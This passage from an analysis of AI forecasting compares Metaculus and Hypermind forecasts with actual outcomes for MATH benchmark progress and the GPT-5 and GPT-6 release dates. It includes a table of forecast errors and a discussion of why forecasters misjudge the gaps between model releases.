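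Careful forecasters also disagreed with one another. In July 2022 Hypermind's median forecast for MATH was too low and Steinhardt's was too high, even though both knew about Minerva and followed the same rules. So whether someone was careful or credulous doesn't predict very well whether their forecast was too high or too low. The evidence they had seen when they made it seems to have mattered at least as much, judging by how much Hypermind's crowd changed its forecast after Minerva.

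### GPT-5 and GPT-6

The day after GPT-4 came out, H559 (2023) opened the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?*, which eventually drew about 1,200 forecasters. Their final median was 14 August 2025, seven days after OpenAI announced the model on 7 August. A second question, *When will GPT-5 be publicly available?* (lbiii, 2024), had a final median of 12 August, five days after the release.

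These misses look much like the last forecast for GPT-4, which was four days late on dschwarz's question. All three err in the direction you would expect from forecasts made shortly before an event. They are little evidence of how well anyone foresaw GPT-5 in 2023. The median forecast as it stood on 16 March 2023, the date Metaculus uses for one of its scores on H559's question, would be a much harder test.

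Many people found GPT-5 disappointing, but accurate date forecasts can't show whether it was worse than careful forecasters had expected. The survey forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI examined are more informative. They were about right on mathematics and too low on cybersecurity. Those results cover the year's best models, so they describe the field's pace in 2025 and only partly GPT-5. Still, they don't suggest that progress had fallen behind what forecasters expected.

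GPT-6 is more revealing, because forecasts are available from about a year before its release. exmateriae opened the Metaculus question *When will OpenAI release GPT-6?* (2025) two weeks after GPT-5's release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The table compares that date with the forecast in three successive months.

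| Date of the forecast | Median | Interquartile range | Signed surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 6 May 2027 | 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028 | −245 days |
| October 2025 | 9 March 2027 | 26 September 2026 to 15 December 2027 | −187 days |
| November 2025 | 27 May 2027 | 27 October 2026 to 16 November 2027 | −266 days |

The release came six to nine months before the median forecasts and earlier than all three interquartile ranges. OpenAI had slowed it down to add safety tests, so the forecasts would otherwise have been further off. Only 15 to 17 people had answered, and the exact error depends slightly on which day counts as the release, since the model went to a limited set of organizations on 3 September and was due to reach paying ChatGPT users within days.

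Forecasters answering Barnett's 2021 question expected GPT-4 too early, while those of late 2025 expected GPT-6 too late, and the gaps between releases may explain why. GPT-3 had followed GPT-2 after 15 months. The 2021 forecasters expected GPT-4 about 27 months after GPT-3, and it took almost 34. GPT-5 then followed GPT-4 after nearly 29 months. The late 2025 forecasters expected GPT-6 after another 19 to 22 months, and it took 13. Each time the forecast fell between the previous gap and the real one, as if people had adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and the gaps also depend on which models OpenAI chooses to give a new number.

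GPT-6 also had a rumored release date. On 8 April 2026, CometAPI (2026), which sells access to AI models, wrote on its blog that the strongest rumors pointed to 14 April. GPT-6 came out 142 days after the rumored date. The rumor was too early and the Metaculus forecasts were too late, and nobody disputes the release date. GPT-6 therefore fits the common summary of GPT-4 better than GPT-4 does. However, this comparison rests on a single rumor that was picked out afterwards, and the Metaculus users had made their forecasts months before the rumor appeared.

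In 2023 Sam Altman said that people expected an actual AGI from GPT-4 and would be disappointed. Soon after GPT-4's release, Metaculus users forecast weak AGI for January 2026. Eight months after that date, at the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to judge whether Astra met the definition. His opinion can't settle how good the Metaculus forecast was, because the question requires a list of particular feats, including exploring all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.
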